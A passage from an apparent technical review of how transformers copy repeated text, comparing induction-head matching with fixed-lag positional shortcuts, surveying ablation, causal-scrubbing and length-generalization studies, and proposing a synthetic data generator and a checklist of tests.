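
In models of up to eight layers, switching it off in the first layer did nearly all the damage. Switching it off in every layer could not have shown this, because the result would look the same if the computation were spread over many layers. Some of the deepest models did spread the computation across layers. With 16 layers and the strongest setting, the first layer accounted for a drop of 0.656 out of 0.921.

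As Maitra and colleagues acknowledge, the ablation does not settle why accuracy fell. Changing the first layer also gives every later layer inputs unlike those it saw in training, so accuracy might have fallen because the later layers malfunctioned. Separating these effects would require activation patching, which the researchers did not do. This method copies chosen internal vectors from one run of a model into another. Restoring only the vectors that carry the matched token would show whether losing them caused the drop.

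Maitra and colleagues' results are also least informative about the models with ordinary attention, which matter most here, because those models have no modification to switch off. They had previous-token heads, and the answer could not be read out after the first layer. Both findings fit the induction circuit, but Maitra and colleagues call these models only "composition-like" because they did not patch the candidate induction heads. They also discount their own automatic classifier, which assigned 153 of the 192 models to the one-layer method, because its output depended on four thresholds they had set.

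### Testing labelled heads away from repeated sequences

Another check is to remove the labelled heads while the model does a different task. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 that handles both text and speech. They gave it sentences paired with recordings, followed by a new sentence to speak. Removing the top-ranked induction heads eliminated the model's ability to learn the task from the examples.

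Such a result shows that the labelled heads matter beyond the test sequences, but not what determines where they attend. On data with a constant period, removing a fixed-lag head would be just as damaging as removing an induction head.

Causal scrubbing tests the proposed mechanism more directly. The experimenter states which inputs each part of a circuit depends on, then replaces all of that part's other inputs with inputs from an unrelated text. If the proposed mechanism is correct and complete, the model should perform as well as before.

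Researchers applied the method to two induction heads in a small two-layer model trained on ordinary text, focusing on tokens after which induction is especially useful. When both heads received unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of this 0.053 increase they could reverse by restoring only the inputs that the standard account of induction requires.

| Part of the induction heads tested | Input that the standard account allows | Share of the difference recovered |
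|---|---|---|
| Values, which determine what the head copies | The token at each attended position | 90% |
| Keys | The token before, supplied by the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries | The current token | 51% |
| All three together | All of the above | 35% |

The standard circuit therefore explained only about a third of what these two heads contributed, although their attention patterns looked like induction. Its account of the queries was the weakest part. The researchers raised the explained share to 86 per cent by letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, including the average contributions of the other first-layer heads, and allowing for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token.

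Fixed lags are unlikely to explain the missing part, because repeats in ordinary text come at irregular distances. Including earlier tokens improved the fit, which suggests that the heads match on more than one token. Allowing two-token matches also improved the fit in Scherlis's replication.

The same kind of substitution could identify a fixed-lag head on repeated random tokens. The experimenter would compute the head's queries and keys from an unrelated sequence without repeats and leave its values unchanged. A fixed-lag head would still attend to the same position and copy the right token, but an induction head would lose the matches it needs, and its contribution to the correct answer should disappear.

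## How pretrained language models copy

A pretrained model that copies a paragraph correctly could have done so by matching words or by counting positions. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* therefore uses highly repetitive strings, in which matching often finds several possible places to copy from but counting still finds only one. In June 2026 the researchers tested five models on these strings: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. They switched off extended reasoning in DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low in Gemini, so those three models had little opportunity to plan or check the copy.

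### Frontier models on repetitive strings

Two of the tasks used strings of 128 to about 4,000 tokens, with only two kinds of token. In one, each token was an *a* with probability 0.95 and a *b* otherwise. In the other, each round repeated the current string with one random token between the two copies. Starting from 0, three rounds might give 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010. In a third task, the models had to rewrite 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements as a Python list. The measurements came from simulated signals that repeated every 2 to 10 values.

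Accuracy fell for every model as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50 per cent. But a single wrong token counted as a failure, so a model with a very low error rate per token could still score poorly. If errors are independent, a model that copies 1,000 tokens correctly half the time gets about one token in 1,400 wrong. At that rate, it would copy 2,000 tokens correctly only a quarter of the time. The paper suggests that the models may have learned a rule that works only for certain lengths, but accuracy would also fall with length if the error rate per token stayed constant.

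In the list task, a model that skips or repeats a whole cycle of a strictly periodic list still writes the right values. The error appears only at the end, where the list is too short or too long.

In a separate test of repetition, the researchers filled each 1,000-token string with copies of a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 tokens, then flipped each token with a probability between 2 and 30 per cent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more of the blocks survived intact.

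These models do not reliably count to the right place in the original, because repetition would not affect a model that did. Matching too short a context would explain the result. At a flip rate of 2 per cent, about 20 tokens break the pattern. The few tokens before each break match many places in the original, and nearly all of those places continue the pattern, so a model that matched only those tokens would usually continue it too. A model that inferred the period and kept the pattern going would make the same mistakes, so the test does not distinguish between the two methods.

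### When matching is not enough

Matching the last two tokens is enough to copy a string such as A B A C A D. The token A is followed by three different tokens, but the pair B A occurs only once and is followed by C.

Runs of the same token are harder to copy. In the strings that are 95 per cent *a*, the average run of *a*s is 20 tokens long. Halfway through such a run, the last five tokens are all *a*, so matching them cannot determine how many more *a*s to write. The model has to either match a context that starts before the run or count the *a*s.

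In the doubled strings, even a very long match can fail to determine what comes next. One such string has 1,023 tokens and begins and ends with the same 511. The copy has to continue after the first 511 and stop after the last 511, so matching the previous 511 tokens is not enough to decide whether to continue or stop. Counting from the marker works at every point in all these strings, so position is the correct basis for copying them.

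### Small models trained to copy

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on strings of up to 100 tokens to study the mechanism. These experiments show what training can produce but are not direct evidence about the frontier models.

After training on evenly mixed zeros and ones, the small models copied evenly mixed strings perfectly but did poorly when one token was much more common than the other. Copying by matching a limited context would produce this pattern. In an even mix, two separate stretches of 13 tokens agree by chance once in 8,192 times, so 13 tokens nearly always identify one place in a 100-token string. If 95 per cent of the tokens are the same, they agree about 27 per cent of the time.

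Training on unbalanced strings largely solved this problem. The models then copied every kind of string in the study almost perfectly, but only up to the training length. This happened with RoPE, ALiBi, no position encoding, and a hybrid of RoPE and no encoding.

The researchers then looked at attention in a RoPE model with two heads in the first layer and one in the second, and concluded that it copies using both position and context. The first layer attended partly to the marker tokens between the original and the copy, which could help the model track how far it has copied. On strings beyond the training length, this attention became discontinuous and eventually broke down. The first layer's attention also showed diagonal stripes, which the researchers interpreted as induction. The second layer attended to the correct positions but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

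The attention maps support the positional part of this conclusion better than the matching part. A head that always attends a fixed distance back would produce the same diagonal stripe. That is the more likely explanation in a first layer, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The regularly spaced errors might come from similar contexts, as the paper proposes, or from RoPE's rotations, which can give positions some distance apart nearly the same score. The failure on unbalanced strings is better evidence of matching, though the models that failed were trained differently from the one whose attention was mapped.

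### A length limit in larger models

The researchers also pretrained models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then trained them to copy unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of strings that the models copied exactly.

| Model | Length 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, 350 million parameters | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| RoPE, 730 million | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
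| RoPE, 1.4 billion | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE, 1.4 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |

The decline here is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. The largest RoPE model scores 99.6 per cent at 1K, and at the same error rate it would still score about 99 per cent at 2K. These models learned to copy in a way that works only near the lengths they trained on.

The last row uses the paper's own encoding, 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If a line break separates the original from the copy, each token is a fixed number of columns from its copy, however long the string is. Counting from a marker then becomes a fixed-lag rule, and the model can copy much longer strings, although accuracy still falls to 61.8 per cent at 8K. This suggests that ordinary RoPE models have trouble with a lag that changes with the string's length,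 not with copying by position in general.

### Unique tokens, repeated tokens and direction

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion on copying strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, some with repeated tokens and some without. The models copied forwards almost perfectly whether or not tokens repeated, but they were consistently worse at copying backwards.

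Repetition caused errors in longer text. The models could copy 500-token passages from recent research papers without a mistake, but they made errors on mock-Latin paragraphs of the same length, which contained only about 70 distinct tokens each. Almost all the errors began at tokens that had more than one successor in the paragraph. In one case, a sentence ended with *tempora magnam*, but *velit* had followed *magnam* earlier. The model wrote *velit* instead of ending the sentence, then continued for several words until it reached *tempora magnam* again.

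The pattern fits a model that matches too short a context, but many errors would probably have begun at ambiguous tokens by chance. For the Llama models, an average of 32 of the 72 distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous. A token that occurs only once cannot be ambiguous, so the ambiguous tokens tend to be the frequent ones, and they probably filled most of the 500 positions.

Interventions provide stronger evidence of matching. Veitsman and colleagues removed the information each source position had taken from the position before it, then used the resulting keys during copying. Forward copying of unique letters collapsed in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. A head that counted positions would not need the preceding token's identity in its keys, so the pretrained models appear to copy such strings by content.

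Backward copying uses a related circuit. The model finds the current token's earlier occurrence and retrieves the token that preceded it, which a previous-token head has already stored at that position. Veitsman and colleagues call the second head in this circuit an anti-induction head. Disabling the circuit severely impaired backward copying but left forward copying intact. Pretraining evidently strengthens the forward circuit more, perhaps because predicting ordinary text more often requires the next word of a repeated phrase than the previous one.

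The difference also appeared in a more practical task, listing the entries of a software change log. Each log had 10 to 25 entries, each with a random identifier. The Llama models listed the entries almost perfectly in their original order but did worse in reverse. The Qwen models could not do the task reliably in either direction.

Fine-tuning removed the directional difference but not the difficulty with repeated tokens. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on sequences of up to 100 tokens, counting the original and the copy together, and tested it on sequences of 101 to 200 tokens.

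| Tokens | Forward copying at the longer lengths | Backward copying at the longer lengths |
|---|---|---|
| All different | Perfect | Perfect |
| Some repeated | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

The model had reached zero training loss on all four tasks, so the decline on repeated tokens shows that it failed to extend what it had learned to longer inputs. The researchers varied the starting position during training so that the model also learned the position codes needed for the test.

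### Why copying unique tokens extends to longer inputs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) works out when a transformer that succeeds on short inputs should also succeed on longer ones. It analyses an idealised form of training that, for each context length *n*, selects a transformer that is correct on every input up to length *n*/2 and is close to the simplest that fits. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights and a penalty for attending to distant tokens based on position alone.

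They proved that if a single algorithm with limited use of position solves the task at every length, this transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n* once *n* is large enough. Such an algorithm can look back a bounded number of places, use position codes that repeat at regular intervals, and compare the tokens themselves at any distance.

The induction circuit meets these conditions when all the tokens are different. The previous-token head attends only to the position just before, and the matching step does not use position. The circuit's choice of next token depends only on the current token and on which pairs of adjacent tokens occur in the original. A fixed vocabulary has a fixed number of possible pairs, so the algorithm does not have to grow with the string.

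When tokens repeat, a list of pairs is no longer enough, because the order of the pairs also matters. Veitsman and colleagues summarise the proof that copying arbitrary strings falls outside the class. Suppose one person has the first half of the input, another has the second half, and they must compute the answer together. The number of bits they must exchange grows only with the logarithm of the input length for tasks in the class, but in proportion to the length for copying, because the first person has to send essentially the whole string.

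The result for unique tokens applies only to strings no longer than the vocabulary, because any longer string must repeat a token. The theorem also does not give the training length at which the guarantee starts to hold, and it covers only models with absolute or no position encodings. Veitsman and colleagues trained small RoPE transformers to copy unique tokens, but the models did not generalize perfectly to longer strings. RoPE models trained to retrieve only one next token did generalize, and applying such a model repeatedly copied the whole string correctly. RoPE transformers can therefore implement a solution that works on longer strings, but training them directly on copying did not produce it.

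The fixed-lag rule meets the same conditions as induction because a constant lag is a bounded distance. Counting from a marker requires a positional lag that grows with the string, which the theory does not allow.

### Induction heads on prose

Copying tests show what models can do when copying is the whole task, but most text requires copying only occasionally. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured how Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, distributes its attention over 2,048-token passages from four novels.

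About 60 per cent of all attention went to "sinks", positions such as the start token that heads attend to when they have nothing useful to retrieve. Of the remaining attention, about half went to the current token and the 64 before it. Only 1.7 per cent of the remaining attention, or about 0.7 per cent of all attention, went to the target of classic one-token induction.

These percentages understate the importance of induction. The target is a single position in a long passage, so 1.7 per cent is usually far more than it would get if attention were spread evenly. The category counts only the latest occurrence of the current token, but a head may copy from an older one. A small amount of attention can also determine the prediction at the few positions where copying helps.

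Oskin also measured whether heads attend more strongly after longer matches. He divided the attention on each matching position by the head's average attention at a similar distance. This largely removes the effect of fixed positional preferences, so a head that always attends at the same distance should score close to 1.

| Tokens that match before the target | Attention relative to the average at that distance |
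|---|---|
| One | 1.71 |
| Two | 3.80 |
| Three or more | 4.6 |

Of the 107 heads in Mistral-7B that responded strongly to one-token matches, 101 responded at least one and a half times as strongly to longer matches. In one layer-18 head, the ratio rose from about 21 for one-token matches to 176 for two-token matches. The model therefore has heads that could resolve a case like A B A C A D by matching more than the current token.

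Some heads also seem to select between earlier occurrences by meaning. Oskin identified 16 heads whose attention was especially useful for predicting what to copy, and compared them with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest matching context. The heads and the rule picked the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads led to the right word when the rule did not, and the occurrence they picked usually shared no preceding token with the current text. For example, after *said the*, they pointed to *sergeant* in the earlier phrase "said my convict to the sergeant". This evidence is only suggestive, because little matching context is expected in cases where the heads and the rule disagree, and Oskin did not remove the heads to test their effect.

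He tested the role of position directly by hiding a seven-digit code in a long document, asking Mistral-7B for it by name, and changing the position encodings of distant tokens without changing the tokens themselves. The model still retrieved every code when all the distant tokens had the same position encoding. Retrieval at this range therefore does not depend on counting back to the right place. Since the altered encodings no longer distinguished the digits, their order was evidently already present in the keys and values the model computed when it first read them.

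### What small-model results predict

Results from small models trained on patterns with a constant period are weak evidence about whether pretrained models use a fixed lag, because repeats in prose come at irregular distances and no single long lag would predict much. Some text does repeat at constant distances, such as tables and logs with lines of equal length, and a pretrained model might learn lags that suit it.

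The small models better show how training data shape a copying rule. Those trained on evenly mixed strings learned a method that failed on repetitive ones, where short contexts are ambiguous. Ordinary text seldom contains hundreds of nearly identical passages, so pretraining also does little to train a model to count through them. The errors on mock Latin and the frontier tests are consistent with this explanation.

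The basic induction circuit also applies to the pretrained models, since their forward copying depended on information about the preceding token. But the simplest version of the circuit leaves out much of what the larger models do, because their heads respond to longer matches and perhaps to meaning.

Frontier models may copy by a mixture of counting and matching, but this is still a conjecture because the only evidence is their accuracy. Examining their errors could test it. A model that matched too short a context would jump to another place with the same preceding tokens and continue correctly from there. A model that miscounted would skip or repeat a few tokens, even where the surrounding text was different. These errors would be easier to tell apart in strings with a few long repeated passages than in strings that repeat every few tokens.

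## Randomising the task so that position alone fails

A positional rule works because some feature of the layout stays the same across training sequences. To defeat the rule, a designer has to vary that feature. Varying other features can make the data look random and still leave the rule 100 per cent accurate.

### What each change defeats

Starting the pattern at a random place is the least effective change. Filler in front of K D W R K D W R shifts both copies by the same amount, so the fixed-lag rule and an absolute table still get every answer right. A random start does defeat a model that always copies from the slots of the first block, as the two-layer model in the six-letter experiment seemed to do. It also trains more of the position codes.

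Drawing a new period for each sequence prevents a fixed lag from working. On Maitra and colleagues' task, this lowered the best single lag's score from 1.000 to 0.065. A designer can lower it further by sampling each motif length with probability inversely proportional to that length, so that all 25 periods supply equally many scored positions. The best lag should then score about 0.048, which is 1/25 plus a few chance matches.

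A model that infers the period can still solve this task by counting. The experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues make that a realistic worry, although their construction needs more heads as the range of lags grows. It uses K heads in the second layer to choose among K consecutive lags, because each head must collect evidence only from every K-th token to avoid mixing up the lags. Periods from 24 to 48 would take 25 heads, more than most small test models have in a layer, but a smaller construction might be enough for exact repeats.

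Varying the distance is also not enough if the start varies with it. When the two gaps are equal, a wider mixture of lengths lowers Kawata and colleagues' max-sum ratio, but the halfway rule is still correct. Drawing the gaps independently means that one no longer determines the other.

Independent gaps leave more positional information than one might expect. If two gaps each range from 3 to 8, their 36 combinations give only 11 sequence lengths. An absolute table can store one answer slot for each length, so it is right in 11 cases out of 36, or 31 per cent, not counting lucky hits. The best fixed lag is right in one case in six.

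A better design keeps every sequence at 19 tokens, the longest length in this example, and puts the trigger and its output at a random place before the final query. The accuracy of both rules then falls to one in 17, about 6 per cent. The gaps in this design are dependent, since one shrinks by as much as the other grows. That does no harm, because the designer needs only that the query's slot give no information about the answer's slot, and here the query's slot never changes. Independent gaps meet this requirement only in part.

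To stop a model from finding the distance once and then counting, the distance has to change partway through the repeat. Inserting a token into the second copy does this:

K D W R M F K D Y W R M F

At the second K, the token to copy is five places back. At the second W, after the inserted Y, it is six places back, and a model that still counts five places predicts M instead of R. (The designer should not score the predictions of Y, which is random, or of the W that follows it.) A model could correct its count after each insertion, but only by matching a token, which amounts to content matching when insertions are frequent.

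Reordering the pieces of the motif, as in the test for heads that infer the period, changes the distance more. But if every sequence has the same layout, a table of absolute positions solves the task.

Drawing the motif's tokens without replacement has no effect on positional rules, but it makes the task a fairer test of matching by removing ambiguity, provided the filler contains no motif tokens. However, a model can then narrow down the answer by ruling out tokens it has already seen twice, and the task no longer tests whether the model can match more than one token.

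Finally, drawing a fresh motif for every sequence prevents memorisation but not positional shortcuts. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, memorisation took over when the pool held fewer than about 740 motifs.

The table applies when the designer makes one change and keeps everything else constant. A rule "fails" if its accuracy is far below 100%, though it may still be above chance.

| Change to the data | Fixed lag | Absolute table | Halfway rule | Inferring the period | Memorised motifs |
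|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, same distance | Works | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| New distance for each sequence | Fails | Can work | Can work | Works | Works |
| Start and distance drawn independently | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Distance changes within the sequence, new layout each time | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| No token twice in a motif | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
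| Fresh motif for each sequence | Works | Works | Works | Works | Fails |

Both "can work" entries concern single-query tasks. If only the second gap varies, the answer is always in the same slot, so a lookup table with one entry is enough. If both gaps vary but stay equal, the halfway rule works. Most of the entries are deduced from the layouts. Experiments support some of them, notably the failure of a fixed lag when the period varies, but nobody has tested every combination on trained models.

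### Designs that researchers use

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) randomised where each sequence started. A two-layer model read eight items, each followed by its label, and then had to label a final item from the same class as one of the eight. These 17 vectors occupied a random window among 65 position slots, so a sequence could start in any of 49 places. The stated aim was to bias the network towards a translation-invariant computation, one that works the same way wherever the sequence is. Looking back a fixed number of positions is also translation-invariant, so the random window alone would not prevent that shortcut. Varying which of the eight items shares the final item's class prevents it.

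Some positional structure remains inside the window, because the labels are always an odd number of places before the final item. In Reddy's simplified model of the network, one parameter controls attention to those places. Guessing among the eight labels in the sequence raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8, and the full network learned to do this before it learned to match. The induction head formed just as abruptly when Reddy held the attention parameter at zero in the simplified model, so this partial shortcut was not a necessary step.

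Reddy's network could also memorise the label of each class. It relied more on the context when there were more classes, which supports using fresh motifs. When some training sequences contained no planned match for the final item, the network always ended up memorising. A repeated-pattern dataset should therefore include an earlier match for every scored prediction.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, used continuous vectors instead of tokens. The context consists of T independent Gaussian vectors, *e*₁ to *e*<sub>T</sub>. The generator picks a hidden index *t*₀ at random from 1 to T − 1, then produces a query *e* and a target *v*:

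$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\,e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon.$$

The query is a noisy version of one context vector. The target is the vector that follows it in the context, multiplied by a fixed matrix *W*<sub>V</sub>, with a little noise added. The matrix C determines how closely the query correlates with its match, which was between about 0.59 and 0.83 in the main experiments. The noise ξ gives the query the same distribution as the context vectors, so the matching vector differs from the others only in its resemblance to the query.

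In Gonon and colleagues' scaling of the task, always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of about 1, and the noise in the target sets a floor of 0.01. Seven of the eight context vectors could precede the answer, and all seven are equally likely to. A model that uses position alone and ignores the query can do no better than average the seven possible answers, which gives an error of 1 − 1/7 + 0.01, or about 0.87.

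Two-layer transformers reached the noise floor. Gonon and colleagues tracked how much each vector attended to the one before it, and how much the query attended to the vector after the hidden match. Both scores stayed low at first, then rose to nearly 1 as the loss dropped. In the run they examined most closely, every head was still near its starting score at step 120. By step 200, the first layer had previous-token heads and the second had induction heads.

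The second score avoids the false positive that a single period allows. A head that always looked the same distance back would average only 1/7, because the distance to the match changes. Gonon and colleagues also varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the context up to 1,024 vectors. Whenever a model solved the task, both scores were high. One-layer models never solved it.

In their comparison of architectures, Gonon and colleagues rightly report that a model built on S4 and a recurrent network failed to solve the task. After 20,000 training steps, the S4 model still had an error of about 0.05, and the recurrent network had an error of 0.2 to 0.4. But these errors are well below 0.87, the calculated minimum for a model that ignores the query, so both networks must have been comparing content too, though less precisely.

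To test whether the mechanism depended on Gaussian data, Gonon and colleagues transferred a trained model to a single-query task that Aditya Singh and colleagues had used, with handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Each sequence contained two labelled characters before the query. They froze the layers between input and output, trained new input and output layers on 50 characters, and tested on 100 others. The model reached 99 per cent accuracy, where guessing between the two labels would give 50. A model trained from scratch needed at least three times as much computation to reach 90 per cent, and never reached 99 within the budget. The frozen attention layers evidently perform a comparison that works on more than Gaussian vectors, although the new input layer may have learned to represent the characters in a way that suits those layers.

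Gonon and colleagues describe two shortcuts that remain when the match is placed at random. If only a small, constant set of tokens ever serves as the match, a model can memorise the set and run induction for those tokens alone. If the matching token has a different distribution from its neighbours, as in an earlier regression task they cite where the matching vector had a shifted mean, a model can recognise it without using the query. In a repeated-pattern task, the corresponding precaution is to draw motif and filler from the same vocabulary, so that every token is sometimes part of a motif and sometimes filler.

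In *RoPE Is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026) wrote three probes that look alike but require different information to solve.

| What the answer requires | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 3141592#0003 | 5, the third digit from the end |
| Content only | a3b7c1?b | 7, the value after b |
| Both | a3b7a9c1?a | 9, the later of the two values for a |

If a model does well on the content-only probe but badly on the one that needs both content and position, Lévy and colleagues attribute the difference to position, because the repeated key is the only change. That is reasonable, but a model can solve the second probe by preferring recent tokens, without counting positions exactly. The position-only probe is harder than copying at a constant lag, because the model has to read the distance from the input.

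Lévy and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on these probes and other artificial tasks, using six or seven position encodings. Models with no encoding did badly when the answer required position, but they had a large advantage on two further retrieval tasks, one of them an induction task. Content matching can therefore work well without explicit position codes, at least in four-layer models.

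Another test by the same researchers targets recency, a positional rule missing from the table above. The prompt assigns a codeword to one topic, continues with up to 2,048 tokens of unrelated text, assigns a different codeword to a second topic, and then asks about the first. A model that copies the most recent codeword gets this wrong. At the longest distance, a one-billion-parameter model with RoPE at its usual setting preferred the correct codeword on only 22 per cent of prompts, so it usually favoured the more recent one. A version whose slowest coordinates rotate even more slowly preferred the correct codeword on about 78 per cent. Designers who place a match at random among several candidates should therefore also check how well the rule "copy the latest candidate" scores.

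### Changing the position codes instead

One can also randomise the position codes instead of the data. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences of up to 40 tokens. At every training step, they drew the position numbers at random from 1 to 2,048 and sorted them, so five tokens might receive positions 31, 412, 440, 1,207 and 1,985. From these numbers, the model can learn the order of the tokens but not how far apart they are in the sequence.

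The aim was to make models work on longer inputs, so the tests used lengths from 41 to 500. The table shows accuracy on two tasks with strings of zeros and ones, where guessing gives 50 per cent. In one, the model has to write the string twice. In the other, the input contains the string twice with one token missing, and the model has to supply that token. Each figure is the best of 30 runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

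| Encoding | Duplicate, ordinary codes | Duplicate, randomised | Missing token, ordinary | Missing token, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 51.7 | 75.1 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| RoPE | 50.9 | 68.9 | 56.5 | 88.7 |
| Sine waves | 50.7 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

Ruoss and colleagues did not train on patterns with a constant period, so the following argument about the fixed-lag rule is an inference. In a 40-token sequence, neighbouring tokens have position numbers about 50 apart on average, and their numbers are consecutive only 2 per cent of the time. A head tuned to a difference of seven in position numbers would almost never find the token seven places back, so the simplest fixed-lag head should fail.

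The same argument applies to the previous-token head, which would have to find the nearest earlier token instead of the one at a set distance. Randomised codes may therefore hinder both mechanisms, and a model that fails to copy with them might lack only this first step of finding the previous token.

Randomised codes also leave position usable, because they stay in order and a model with enough layers could in principle count tokens. On the missing-token task, a model can't locate the answer by matching a single zero or one, yet the relative version was perfect up to 500 tokens. It must have either used the tokens' order to work out which ones correspond or matched several neighbours at once, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. A designer who wants to exclude positional solutions therefore still needs to vary the data.

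Ruoss and colleagues note that the designer has to choose the maximum position in advance, and that a maximum far above the sequence lengths would leave many codes too rare for the model to learn. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, replace the whole numbers with random continuous values. They report gains on longer inputs and on commonsense questions, and the method works with sinusoidal encodings, RoPE and ALiBi. Like the earlier method, it addresses length rather than the choice between position and content.

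The encoding that Lévy and colleagues propose relies more on content. It changes only the pairs of RoPE coordinates that rotate too slowly to complete a turn within the training length. For these, it replaces the token's position number with a number that each head computes mostly from the token's content. They tested it by listing up to 256 keys with their values in random order and asking for one value. With 256 keys, their model chose the right value 30.5 per cent of the time, and no other encoding exceeded 7.25 per cent. Most of this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the computed numbers among the tokens. But the positional shortcut is still available, because the fast-rotating coordinate pairs still encode exact position and the hand-built fixed-lag head uses those pairs.

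### A generator that combines the changes

The generator proposed below draws on the designs above. It varies the start, the distances and the motif, and changes the distance within every sequence. The accuracies given for it are calculated, not measured on trained models.

```
vocabulary: 128 tokens      sequence length N: 128

for every training sequence:
    lengths = 8 random whole numbers from 2 to 6
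    M       = sum of lengths
    motif   = M different tokens, chosen at random
    pieces  = the motif cut, in order, into these lengths
    pool    = all tokens that are not in the motif

    gaps    = 10 whole numbers, 0 or more, that add up to N - 2*M
              (choose among all such lists with equal probability)

    write gaps[1] random tokens from pool
    write the motif
    put the pieces in a random order
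    for i = 1 to 8:
        write gaps[i+1] random tokens from pool
        write piece i
        score the predictions of its second to last tokens
    write gaps[10] random tokens from pool
```

A short version with three pieces of two tokens might look like this, with filler in lower case:

b K D W R M F e g M F c W R K D h

The model is scored on whether it predicts F after the second M, R after the second W and D after the second K. The tokens to copy are 3, 8 and 12 places back, respectively. If the model finds the distance 3 at the first pair and keeps using it, it wrongly predicts M after the second W and the filler token *c* after the second K.

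Scoring excludes the first token of each piece, because nothing in the context determines which piece comes next. Every other token in a piece follows a token that occurred exactly once before, so first-order matching always predicts it correctly. The other rules should score roughly as follows on the full-size version.

| Rule | Expected accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Match the current token | 100 |
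| Best fixed lag | 1 to 2 |
| Best absolute table | 3 |
| Find the distance in the first piece, then keep it | 12 to 13 |
| Guess among motif tokens that have not yet come back | 14 |

The absolute table does better than the fixed lag because the first copy nearly always covers certain slots, such as slot 20. The motif averages 32 tokens, so always copying slot 20 is right about once in 32 tries. The last figure assumes a 32-token motif and a rule that is given the set of tokens in it. This figure is the highest of the four because guessing gets easier as fewer tokens remain, and the final guess is certain. Leaving a few tokens out of the second copy would make this process of elimination less effective.

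A model could still combine matching with position by matching the first token of each piece and then copying the rest from the same distance. The first scored prediction in each piece therefore needs its own accuracy figure, because at that point the model has no earlier token in the piece from which to learn the distance. A low figure there is ambiguous, since a model that needs two matching tokens would also fail at that point and recover at the next prediction. Using only two-token pieces would prevent this counting, but it would also leave no longer matches to observe.

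### What to check, and in what order

The easy checks come first because they can make the more laborious ones unnecessary. If copying from a fixed lag solves the task, measuring attention cannot show that the model needed to match tokens. If the model fails at a new period, it may have no induction head to look for.

1. **Score simple rules on the data before training.** The absolute table, the latest candidate and the guess among leftover tokens belong in this check alongside the fixed lags that Maitra and colleagues scored. A few thousand sequences are enough.

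2. **Train an ordinary one-layer model as a control.** Song and colleagues and Gonon and colleagues both found that one layer could not solve their randomised tasks. On the generator above, a small one-layer model that scored well over 14 per cent would suggest a shortcut that the designer had missed.

3. **Test at unseen periods.** For a model trained at a constant period, the new period should not divide the old one. For a model trained on the generator, plain back-to-back repeats at periods such as 20, 37 and 60 would serve. Whatever the training data, the wrong answers should go on record along with the accuracy.

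4. **Change one token in the second copy.** This separates matching from counting, even when the model infers the period. A model that matches two or more tokens may give an unclear result, so the altered token should sometimes come with its old predecessor as well. None of the small training studies ran this test.

5. **Shift the position codes of the second copy and leave the tokens alone.** Adding 5 to every position number in the second copy should make a fixed-lag head copy five places too far along the motif, or attend to nothing useful near the end. An induction circuit should lose at most the first prediction, because its previous-token head works within each copy and its matching step doesn't use position. All the codes must stay within the range that the model saw in training. This is also a proposal, though Oskin's changes to the codes of distant tokens in Mistral-7B and the shuffling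 by Lévy and colleagues used the same idea. A model that infers the period may adapt to the shift, so this test can't replace the changed token.

6. **Intervene on the suspected heads.** Computing a head's keys from an unrelated sequence, with its values intact, should make an induction head lose its target but not a fixed-lag head. Restoring only the part of the keys that carries the preceding token would then show whether that information is enough to bring the copying back.
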